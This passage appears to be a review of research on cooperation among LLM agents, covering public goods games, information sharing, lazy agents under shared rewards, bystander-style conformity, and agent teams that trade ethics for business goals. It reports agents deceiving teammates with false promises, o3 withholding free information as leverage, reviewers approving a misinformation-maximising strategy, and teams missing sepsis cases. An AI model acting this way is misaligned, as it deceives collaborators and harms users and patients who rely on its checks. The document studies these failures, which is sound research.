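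Cooperation also doesn't rise or fall steadily with newer models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger and later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 56.8% for version 3. A company that only upgrades its agents to a newer model could therefore see a large change in how much they cooperate.

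*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found no sign that frontier reasoning models refuse to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time. Across the three models, the rate was 61.9% when the other player had a good reputation and 41.5% when it had a bad one, a difference that would not appear if the models always chose the dominant move.

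The same model can cooperate often in one experiment and rarely in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and 8.3% of the time in Affonso's. Li and Shirado asked for a single decision, and their cooperative option began "Give 100 points to your partner". Affonso labeled the options with meaningless letters, announced ten rounds and included opponents that always defected. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's single rounds but gave 72% of its tokens in the longer game with sanctions. Any of these differences could affect the results, and no experiment has varied them all on the same model.

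Most of the evidence on 2026 models comes from two-player games, which may make cooperation easier. In these games, an agent can respond to a selfish partner by defecting against that partner alone. In a public goods game, it can only withhold its contribution, which also hurts the generous members.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had groups of three agents play a public goods game that the agents knew would last ten rounds. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, none of them reasoning models, contributed about 40% to 60% of the time at first, then less and less. So models can drift into free-riding without special training in reasoning. People often do the same in repeated public goods games. Some agents had instructions to be selfish, though, which probably lowered the averages.

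Huynh and colleagues also varied how many points agents lost by contributing. With a multiplier of 1.1, an agent that contributed 10 points got back 3.67 of them, and with a multiplier of 2.9 it got back 9.67. Agents contributed more when they lost less, as we would expect if the loss is part of why they hold back. Cooperation also fell faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English, although the payoffs were the same.

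A game with no known end gives agents more reason to cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents to aim for long-term reward and gave each round a 99% chance of leading to another. They tested seven open models in four games, including a public goods game, and had them reason before every move. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time regardless of how many past rounds they could see. In the other 18, cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds. Llama-4-Scout, for example, contributed in 82.6% of rounds when it saw the last two rounds and in 45.8% when it saw the last 80.

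Liu and colleagues think agents go on retaliating because a long record still shows them old betrayals. When they replaced the real history with an equally long cooperative one, much of the cooperation returned. Removing the reasoning step often increased cooperation too. But agents that kept cooperating wrote more about the future in their reasoning, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as the amount.

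To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in the four games, including three that the examples didn't cover. This is good evidence that reasoning can support cooperation. However, although the researchers chose the examples for their style, 98% of them ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate from those decisions rather than from the reasoning.

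### Larger groups and agents that talk

Larger groups are harder to keep cooperative. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided the expense of querying a model on every turn by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write each strategy once and turn it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic".

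The programs then played a 20-round public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The researchers imagined 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After each set of games, a user compared scores with a randomly chosen peer and might copy that peer's choice:

probability of copying = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(own score − peer's score))

Scores ran from 0 to 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time. Even this mild pressure to copy success had a strong effect in large groups. In groups of four, 40% of users still had collective agents at the end, and the population achieved 65% of the possible gain from cooperation. In groups of 64, only 11% had collective agents, and the population achieved 4% of the possible gain.

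Part of the reason is that an agent loses more by contributing in a larger group when the multiplier stays the same. Here it loses half of its contribution in a group of four and 97% in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more, so some consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and their high scores attract imitators. The simulation shows where imitation would lead under these rules, but it doesn't predict real customers' choices, which also depend on price and habit.

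None of the agents above could talk to each other. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave four agents a shared supply of apples and let them send messages. In each of 30 rounds, an agent either harvested or cleaned up waste. Harvesters split the apples among themselves and cleaners got none, but the supply shrank if too much waste built up. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four agents had to clean each round to keep waste from growing.

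All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. Each had private instructions to be benevolent, to be deceptive or just to maximise its own payoff. The table shows the results when one agent had different instructions from the other three.

| Group | Odd one out, silent | Each of the others, silent | Odd one out, with messages | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
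| 1 deceptive, 3 payoff-maximising | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| 1 payoff-maximising, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |

Without messages, an agent whose only goal was to maximise its payoff exploited benevolent teammates as much as a deceptive agent did. With messages, the payoff-maximising agent earned less than its teammates, while the deceptive agent earned nearly twice as much as it had without them. In 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had promised to clean, and its teammates cleaned more often than they had without messages.

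With benevolent teammates, the group's total payoff rose slightly when a deceptive agent could send messages, from 10.2 to 11.3 points a round. An operator who looked only at the total would think communication had helped, although the three agents doing most of the cleaning were worse off. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would deceive its teammates unprompted, because the deceptive agents were following instructions.

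### Rivalry between teams

Competition with another team can make agents more cooperative, at least towards their own side. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with six agents under three sets of rules. In the first, each agent played all the others and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest team score, and agents played only against the other team. The third combined the two: agents played teammates and rivals, with both personal and team goals.

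| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when the game combined rivalry with repeated play. Cogito didn't, but it also did worse on the researchers' questions about the game. Tonini and Galke conclude that this combination promotes cooperation, in line with a theory about human evolution.

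The rise may simply come from giving agents a team goal, not from rivalry. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent that wants a high team score should cooperate with teammates even if there is no other team to beat. No tournament gave agents a team goal without a rival, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from the goal and how much from the rivalry.

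The averages also don't show who benefited. Six of the 15 matches under the combined rules were between teammates. If agents always cooperated with teammates and never with rivals, and all matches were equally long, the cooperation rate would be 40%, close to Phi4's actual rate. Tonini and Galke confirm that most of the increase came from matches within teams. Agents also cooperated more on the first move, before they knew whom they were facing, but two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating then could have been a reasonable gamble.

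An agent that contributes more to its own side can thus also harm outsiders. If it defects against a cooperative rival, it raises its team's score from 3 points to 5 and cuts the rival's from 3 to 0. Telling an agent to get the highest team score therefore encourages it to be generous to teammates and exploit outsiders. Outsiders can also lose when there is no rivalry. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that collected training data so aggressively that they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. The crawlers' developers got the data, while the sites paid for the traffic.

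### Is low contribution a fault?

Whether an agent that contributes little is misbehaving depends on what it was supposed to do. When Huynh and colleagues told some agents to be selfish, GPT-4o never contributed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time. GPT-4o followed its instructions more closely, so it would be odd to call it the worse model for this. Whoever wrote the instructions is mainly responsible for the result.

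Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so o1-mini's free-riding reflects how the model interpreted the situation. But their prompts nudged agents towards thinking about their own scores by showing each agent its total payoff so far and its rank in earlier rounds, and by instructing it to reason deeply about the best strategy. These cues could reasonably suggest a contest. Li and Shirado also set no goal, and their prompts had no ranking, so their results are slightly better evidence of what models do by default.

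In real work, how much an agent should contribute also depends on whose resources it is spending. An agent acting for one customer may have no authority to spend that customer's budget on something that mainly benefits others, so a very generous agent could be at fault. If one company owns the whole team, maximising each agent's own payoff is the wrong goal, because only the team's total payoff matters to the company.

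Low contribution is easier to criticise when a model has been instructed to be altruistic. Willis and colleagues obtained collective strategies from Claude, GPT and Gemini for a four-player game. Across every possible history, Claude's strategies contributed 68% of the time, GPT's 67% and Gemini's only 39%. On average, Gemini's came closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had just done so. That is a cautious reading of "altruistic", although many of those histories involved uncooperative partners, and refusing to support them is not obviously wrong.

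Selfish strategies can also earn little for the agents that use them. When everyone used GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies, groups earned almost the lowest possible total, about 1 point per agent in each round instead of the 2 they would have earned by contributing fully. In a group of four, an agent that contributes once to test the others risks only half a point and could gain a point in every later round if they respond by contributing, so a competent selfish agent should at least try it. In a group of 64, the agent would lose almost a full point and the others would barely notice the contribution, so better reasoning by one agent is unlikely to help unless someone changes the rules.

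## Do agents hold back when they have nothing to gain by it?

Some agents do hold back when they have nothing to gain by it. In the main experiment on this question, several models from 2025 withheld information that they could have shared without any loss to themselves, although they were instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. Agents can also learn to contribute almost nothing when developers train them together, and some newer models check for harm less often in a team than when working alone. These failures look similar but probably have different causes.

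Self-interest can explain why an agent free-rides, but not why it withholds help when it gains nothing by doing so. The cause must then lie in the model, either in its training or in how it interprets the situation. But an agent whose payoff is the same either way also has no selfish reason to help, so whether it helps depends on how well it follows its instructions.

### Withholding free information

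Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which sharing information is useful and the sender loses nothing by it. Ten agents running on the same model play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can send as many requests and pieces as they like, and they keep a copy of anything they send. Each completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent has instructions to maximise total revenue and cooperate.

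The best strategy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit:

10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds ÷ 2) = 200 tasks

A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204 on average, slightly more than 200 because agents gradually collected pieces they needed later. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

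Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, reaching 79% of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the smaller and generally weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, general ability had no clear relationship with the number of tasks completed, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to share or that they played badly. To find out which, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the necessary requests, so the result depended mainly on whether agents answered them. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows what percentage of the ceiling each model reached.

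| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Replies automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

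o3 could clearly play the game, since it reached 95% when it didn't have to rely on other agents for replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

In this game, refusals can keep a team from finishing much even when its members usually help. In the normal version, o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. If each of four pieces had an independent 60% chance of arriving, all four would arrive only 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). This exaggerates the loss, because agents can ask again.

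o3-mini's results show a flaw in the test of willingness. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the ceiling. Automating its requests should have helped or made no difference, but its score fell to 17%. The automatic requests seem to have disrupted its play. With automatic requests, o3-mini also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, and o3 submitted 43%. Failing to submit a task it could complete doesn't mean a model is withholding information, so the low scores in the middle column overstate how unwilling these models were to share.

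### Did the agents know that sharing was free?

The agents wrote private notes before acting, and o3's notes suggest that it often held back on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched the agents' notes for phrases about withholding or gaining leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A selfish agent has some reason to bargain, since it might get a piece it needs by refusing to send its own first, but bargaining makes no sense for an agent trying to maximise the group's revenue, because every delay costs the group money.

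Some agents may also have thought that they would lose any information they sent. In its notes, another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have retained the information anyway. The published prompt describes sending as a transfer and doesn't state that the sender keeps a copy, though agents could work this out from their own lists. The prompt also included a board showing every agent's revenue and a warning that agents could alter the information they sent, both of which could make a cooperative task look like a contest.

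An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acts. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' accounts of who was responsible for a decision had little connection with how far they had compromised. In the information game, only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding, yet when software made the requests, it scored almost as badly as o3.

### Protocols, bonuses and limited visibility

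Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the normal game. The first added an explicit protocol to the instructions, telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request and submit as soon as they can. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

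| Model | Normal game | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
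| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |

The researchers conclude that protocols help models that lack ability and bonuses help models that are unwilling to share. Only o3 fits this rule well. GPT-5 mini looked just as unwilling as o3 in the earlier test, but it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, and o3-mini gained most from limited visibility. One reason may be that the protocol included an instruction to share as well as instructions on how to play. The original instruction to cooperate may have been too vague, at least for GPT-5 mini.

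Limited visibility helped most of the weaker models and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average by 15%. The researchers hid the revenue board but also removed the public messages and the notes, so the results don't show whether hiding the board made agents less competitive.

All eight models are now out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's agents share information. The experiments on 2026 models described below use different tasks, and none tests whether an agent will share information with a colleague when it loses nothing by doing so.

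### Agents that learn to do nothing

Training can also teach agents to hold back. Some developers train the members of a team together using reinforcement learning, in which agents attempt many problems and behaviour that leads to success becomes more likely. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system of this kind called ReMA. One agent plans how to solve a maths problem, another does the calculations, and they take turns until they reach an answer. They share a single reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

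After training, the calculating agent often sent a blank message or repeated what the planner had just said. The planner did almost all the work. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as a recurring failure of teams trained on a shared reward.

Zhang and colleagues measured what a message contributed by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. If the predictions barely changed, the message had contributed little. Both agents had a substantial influence before training, but the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. This method measures influence rather than quality, so a bad suggestion that the planner followed would also score highly.

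It would be a mistake to picture one agent exploiting the other. Both ran on the same copy of the model, with different instructions, so the model saved nothing by leaving the work to its other role. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which averages the learning signal over the turns in a conversation:

weight of each turn = 1 ÷ number of turns

Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in three turns and the other in six. Each turn has a weight of 1/3 in the short conversation and 1/6 in the long one. If the signals are otherwise equal, training reinforces the choice that led to the short conversation twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with blank or trivial messages tended to be shorter, so this weighting favored them.

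The explanation is incomplete, because a wrong answer produces a penalty instead of a reward. Zhang and colleagues say that the shorter conversation then receives the smaller penalty, but their formula implies the opposite, since dividing a penalty by fewer turns makes the penalty per turn larger. The averaging therefore favours short conversations only when the team answers correctly, so its overall effect depends on how often that happens.

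Removing the averaging reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so the researchers also gave each message credit for its influence on the next one. They averaged this credit over similar messages from other attempts so that it depended less on exact wording. Finally, they trained the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when this made a correct answer more likely.

With a small Qwen model, the corrected system averaged 58.4% on seven maths tests, compared with 52.0% for ReMA. A single agent trained in the usual way scored 55.1%, better than the ReMA team. Each part of the correction seems to have helped. On one set of competition problems, the full system scored 62.5%, compared with 55.0% with the averaging restored, 52.5% without the credit for influence and 57.5% without restarts. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies had a much smaller effect, raising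 ReMA's score on another test from 74.4% to 75.6%.

### Giving each agent its own credit

A shared reward can encourage idleness even without the averaging. If the planner's advice is useless but the other agent solves the problem anyway, training rewards both. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, instead compare the team's result with what it would have achieved without the agent:

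agent's credit = team's reward − reward with the agent removed

The test paired a Thinker, which works through a problem, with a Solver, which writes the answer. To determine the Thinker's credit, the Solver also answered alone. If the Solver was right both alone and with help, the Thinker received no credit. If the Thinker's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, its credit was negative.

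This method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the main maths test with all four models in the first experiment. Results on other tests were less consistent. On one set of competition problems, it raised a small Qwen model's score from 20% to 35% but lowered a larger Qwen model's from 57.5% to 45%. The method also requires extra computation, and the researchers didn't give the shared-reward system a matching amount.

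Crediting each agent for its own contribution probably matters more in large teams. An agent trained on a shared reward is also rewarded or penalised for its teammates' luck, and the more teammates it has, the harder it is to detect its own contribution. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), the noise in one agent's individual signal was 41% of the noise in the shared reward with three agents and 9% with nine. But the less noisy signal didn't improve training in the team of three.

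A shared reward doesn't always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective reward and lets the agents learn their own roles. It cites earlier game-playing agents that did as well with a team reward alone as with more elaborate methods of assigning credit. Those agents were not language models, but their results suggest that laziness depends on the details of training and not just on sharing a reward.

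### Is there a bystander effect?

People are less likely to help in an emergency when they think others could help too. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and it is closely related to loafing. They usually attribute it to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible when others are present.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for something similar in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through a long computer log. They always included a wrong code in the prompt as a preliminary guess. In some conditions, they also told the model that one or more named AI models would review its answer.

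The reviewers in Shehata and Li's experiment existed only as descriptions in the prompt, which kept the conditions the same across 22,500 trials but meant that nobody took over any work. The prompt left out the reviewer's opinion when there was only one, but stated that all the reviewers had agreed on the wrong code when there were two or more. The task used material from three existing benchmarks, and the table shows how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered correctly.

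| Model and background material | No reviewers | One, no stated view | Two, agreeing on the wrong code | Five, agreeing on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
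| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |

Claude's accuracy hardly changed with the number of reviewers. It was perfect with two of the backgrounds and stayed between 50% and 52% with the third.

Despite the title, most of these results look like conformity. If models were leaving the work to others, accuracy should have fallen when the first reviewer appeared, but it changed by 4 percentage points or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and background. The large drop came when the prompt also announced a wrong consensus. With that announcement, accuracy was usually higher with five reviewers than with two, whereas it should have fallen further if the cause were diffusion of responsibility. This comparison isn't exact, because the mix of reviewers changed along with their number.

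GPT-5.4 also did much of the work before giving the wrong answer, whereas a loafing model would have skipped more of the reasoning. On SWE-bench with two reviewers, it adopted the wrong code in 74% of trials, yet its written reasoning averaged 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts, compared with 4.9 without reviewers.

The exception is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when it had a single reviewer who had expressed no view. It adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those trials. Mostly it didn't engage with the suggestion and failed to give the right code, as we might expect from a model leaving the problem to its reviewer. But this happened in only one of nine combinations, and a change in how the model interpreted the prompt could also explain it.

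### Who checks the whole system?

Better evidence on responsibility comes from live teams. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting projects and two programming tasks. Each set a business goal against an ethical one. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals and worse on ethics than the same model working alone.

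In the consulting teams, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections often ignored ethical issues. When agents did raise concerns, their colleagues stopped emailing them. In the programming teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent wrote a balanced news recommendation system, then approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may discourage agents from checking their own work, because each assumes that safety is someone else's job. This is a plausible interpretation of the transcripts, but the cause was not measured.

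Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then tried to measure it, using five Claude models up to Mythos Preview. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27:

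(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents couldn't meet both goals, so the researchers looked at which one the agents gave up. A single agent built the whole program, while a team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview's teams than for a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

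To find out why, another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, single agents caught 24.1 points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 3.9 points:

share of the gap explained = (24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 = 84%

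In a second task, in which agents built a news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of a 12.4-point gap, and that share could have been due to chance. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points. So diffusion of responsibility may account for much of the problem on one task and little of it on another. Even the 84% doesn't prove causation, because the researchers didn't control which teams ran tests, and teams that tested their program may also have been more careful in other ways.

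Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the whole program, and permission to edit any part of it, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility would predict roughly this result, but the manager had given each programmer one part to write, and the agents may simply have stayed within their assignments, as their developers trained them to do. The programmer in charge of safety was given both responsibility and new authority, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

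Newer models haven't steadily improved. Shen and colleagues found that the gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 on the consulting projects and the sepsis task, but remained on the news recommender. In another study, the later Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had large gaps on the sepsis task, although that study organised its teams differently. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose ethics scores were low even when it worked alone.

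### How to tell the causes apart

The simplest test of whether o3 misread the information game would be to add one sentence saying that senders keep a copy of what they send. If o3 then shared freely, its bargaining was probably a reasonable response to the mistaken belief that sending information meant losing it. If it kept bargaining, an experimenter could hide only the revenue board to see whether showing individual earnings made the game look competitive.

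A habit learned in joint training should be absent before training and should follow the agent into new teams. Zhang and colleagues compared behavior before and after training, and the comparison is good evidence that training caused the idleness. They could test whether the habit carries over by pairing the trained calculating agent with an untrained planner. The agent would have learned a general habit if it still sent blank messages when the planner clearly needed help, but if it started working again, it would have adapted to a partner that did everything.

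To separate conformity from loafing, an experiment has to vary the number of reviewers independently of their opinions. Shehata and Li could have tested five reviewers who stated no view and, separately, one reviewer who endorsed the wrong code. If the model is loafing, it should check less and give more wrong answers as reviewers are added, even if they are silent. Conformity should appear with a single mistaken reviewer and disappear when the reviewers say nothing.

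To test for diffusion of responsibility, the experimenter should keep an agent's assignment, tools and authority the same and change only whether it believes that someone else is checking the finished product. An agent that runs fewer tests when it believes this is relying on the other checker, whereas one that never tests anything outside its own part, whatever it believes, is just following a narrow assignment. Bose plans a bystander experiment in which several agents share a live channel, which would avoid having to describe imaginary colleagues to the model.

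## Does behaviour in games predict behaviour in real work?

How a model plays economic games is related to how well a team of its copies carries out a simulated research project. But the main study of this link does not show that more cooperative models do better work, and it did not measure favouritism or free-riding in that work. In more realistic experiments, agents have overloaded a shared system, failed to use each other's information and fought over conflicting tasks. In one real incident, agents did the opposite of free-riding and helped others to their own detriment.

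### Six games and a research project

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models from 12 families. Each model played six games 50 times, usually with ten agents in two groups of five.

| Game | What each agent chooses | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort from 0 to 10 | 2 × the lowest effort among all ten − its own effort |
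| Common pool | How many tokens to take, up to 10, from a pool of 100 | Tokens taken + a tenth of 3 × what is left |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, then whether to fine members of its own group | The same − 1 per token spent on fines − 2 per token of fines received |
| Collective risk | How many of 10 tokens to pay in, in each of ten rounds | Tokens kept, with a 50% chance of losing them all if the ten pay in less than 100 |
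| O-Ring | How many units to withdraw, up to 10, from a pool of 200 | 20 if both groups succeed − its own withdrawal |
| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between itself, its group and everyone | Tokens kept + a share of each pool |

The common pool is the clearest test of free-riding. An agent that takes a token gains 1 and loses 0.3 from its share of what is left, so it is always 0.7 better off, but the ten agents as a group have a net loss of 2. Each agent ends up with 30 if nobody takes anything and 10 if everyone takes the maximum.

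In the weakest-link game, by contrast, a free-rider gains nothing. If everyone chooses an effort of 10, an agent that drops to 9 lowers its own payoff from 10 to 9. An agent has a good reason to choose a low effort only if it expects another agent to do so.

Kumar and colleagues call a model's average choices in the six games its cooperative profile. Models came close to the best outcome for everyone in 64% of weakest-link games, but in only 2.4% of public goods games and 0.5% of common-pool games. Larger models came closer on average. Reasoning models did not clearly differ from the rest, which is further evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes agents selfish.

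The same models then did simulated research. Each project had four teams, which in turn prepared a dataset, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. Each team had two or three agents and worked from files that earlier teams had left. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew what a correct report should contain. The teams shared a token budget of between $0.50 and $10, and agents were told to finish quickly when it ran low.

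Kumar and colleagues sampled 3,473 combinations of model and settings and completed 17,388 runs. Running every combination would have taken 49,200. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality (sound methods and specific results) and completeness (whether all seven sections were there). Human experts also rated 50 of the reports, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

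### What the games predicted

The statistical analysis does two things at once. It estimates each model's underlying tendency in each game, relying less on averages that varied a lot from one play to the next. It also looks for the weights that best predict the report scores:

predicted score = baseline + weight × tendency, for each of the six games + weight × value, for each control

The controls include model size and tests of general knowledge, maths and instruction following. They are there because a capable model might both play the games well and write good reports, which would create a link between the two even if cooperation made no difference.

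The table shows the weights for the games. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each weight is the change in the predicted score when a model's tendency is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. A standard deviation measures how far models typically are from the average.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
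| Larger payments in collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More withdrawal in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| More taken from the common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to own group in public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

O-Ring is the only game in which models' behaviour correlated in the same direction with the accuracy, completeness and quality of their reports. Models that withdrew more in O-Ring wrote worse reports, especially less complete ones. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality.

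In these results, cooperation is not consistently linked to better work. The more cooperative choice is fairly easy to identify in four of the games (weakest-link, public goods and the two common pools). Of the 12 weights for these games, four link cooperation to better reports, seven link it to worse ones, and one is unclear. The title's claim that profiles predict performance can still be right, since a profile can be useful for prediction even if some parts of it are linked to better work and others to worse. But a developer couldn't rely on simply choosing the model that cooperates most.

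Some of the weights are also hard to take at face value. Quality can't go above 1, yet the weight of 0.651 implies that if one model takes two standard deviations more from the common pool than another, its reports should score 1.3 points higher. This makes sense only if something else usually cancels the effect, and the weight of −0.520 for the version with sanctions cancels most of it. Models that take a lot in one version probably take a lot in the other, so the analysis has few cases that can separate the two effects. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both versions, its predicted accuracy falls by 0.045, while quality rises by 0.131 and completeness by 0.354. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a similar overlap explains another odd result, that models with more general knowledge wrote less complete reports.

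The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model has only one profile, however many reports it writes, so 41 models provide only 41 profiles. From these, the analysis estimates separate effects for eleven traits, six from the games and five from the controls. It also has no term for anything else that makes a particular model good or bad at this work, so it treats each model's 85 or so results as independent evidence about its profile. The uncertainty ranges are therefore probably much too narrow.

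Kumar and colleagues checked whether the report scores had influenced their estimates of how models played. When they estimated the tendencies from the games alone, every weight kept its sign, although three of the 18 changed from clear to unclear or the reverse. The analysis then explained 41% of the variation in quality, down from 53%. This check doesn't address the small number of models.

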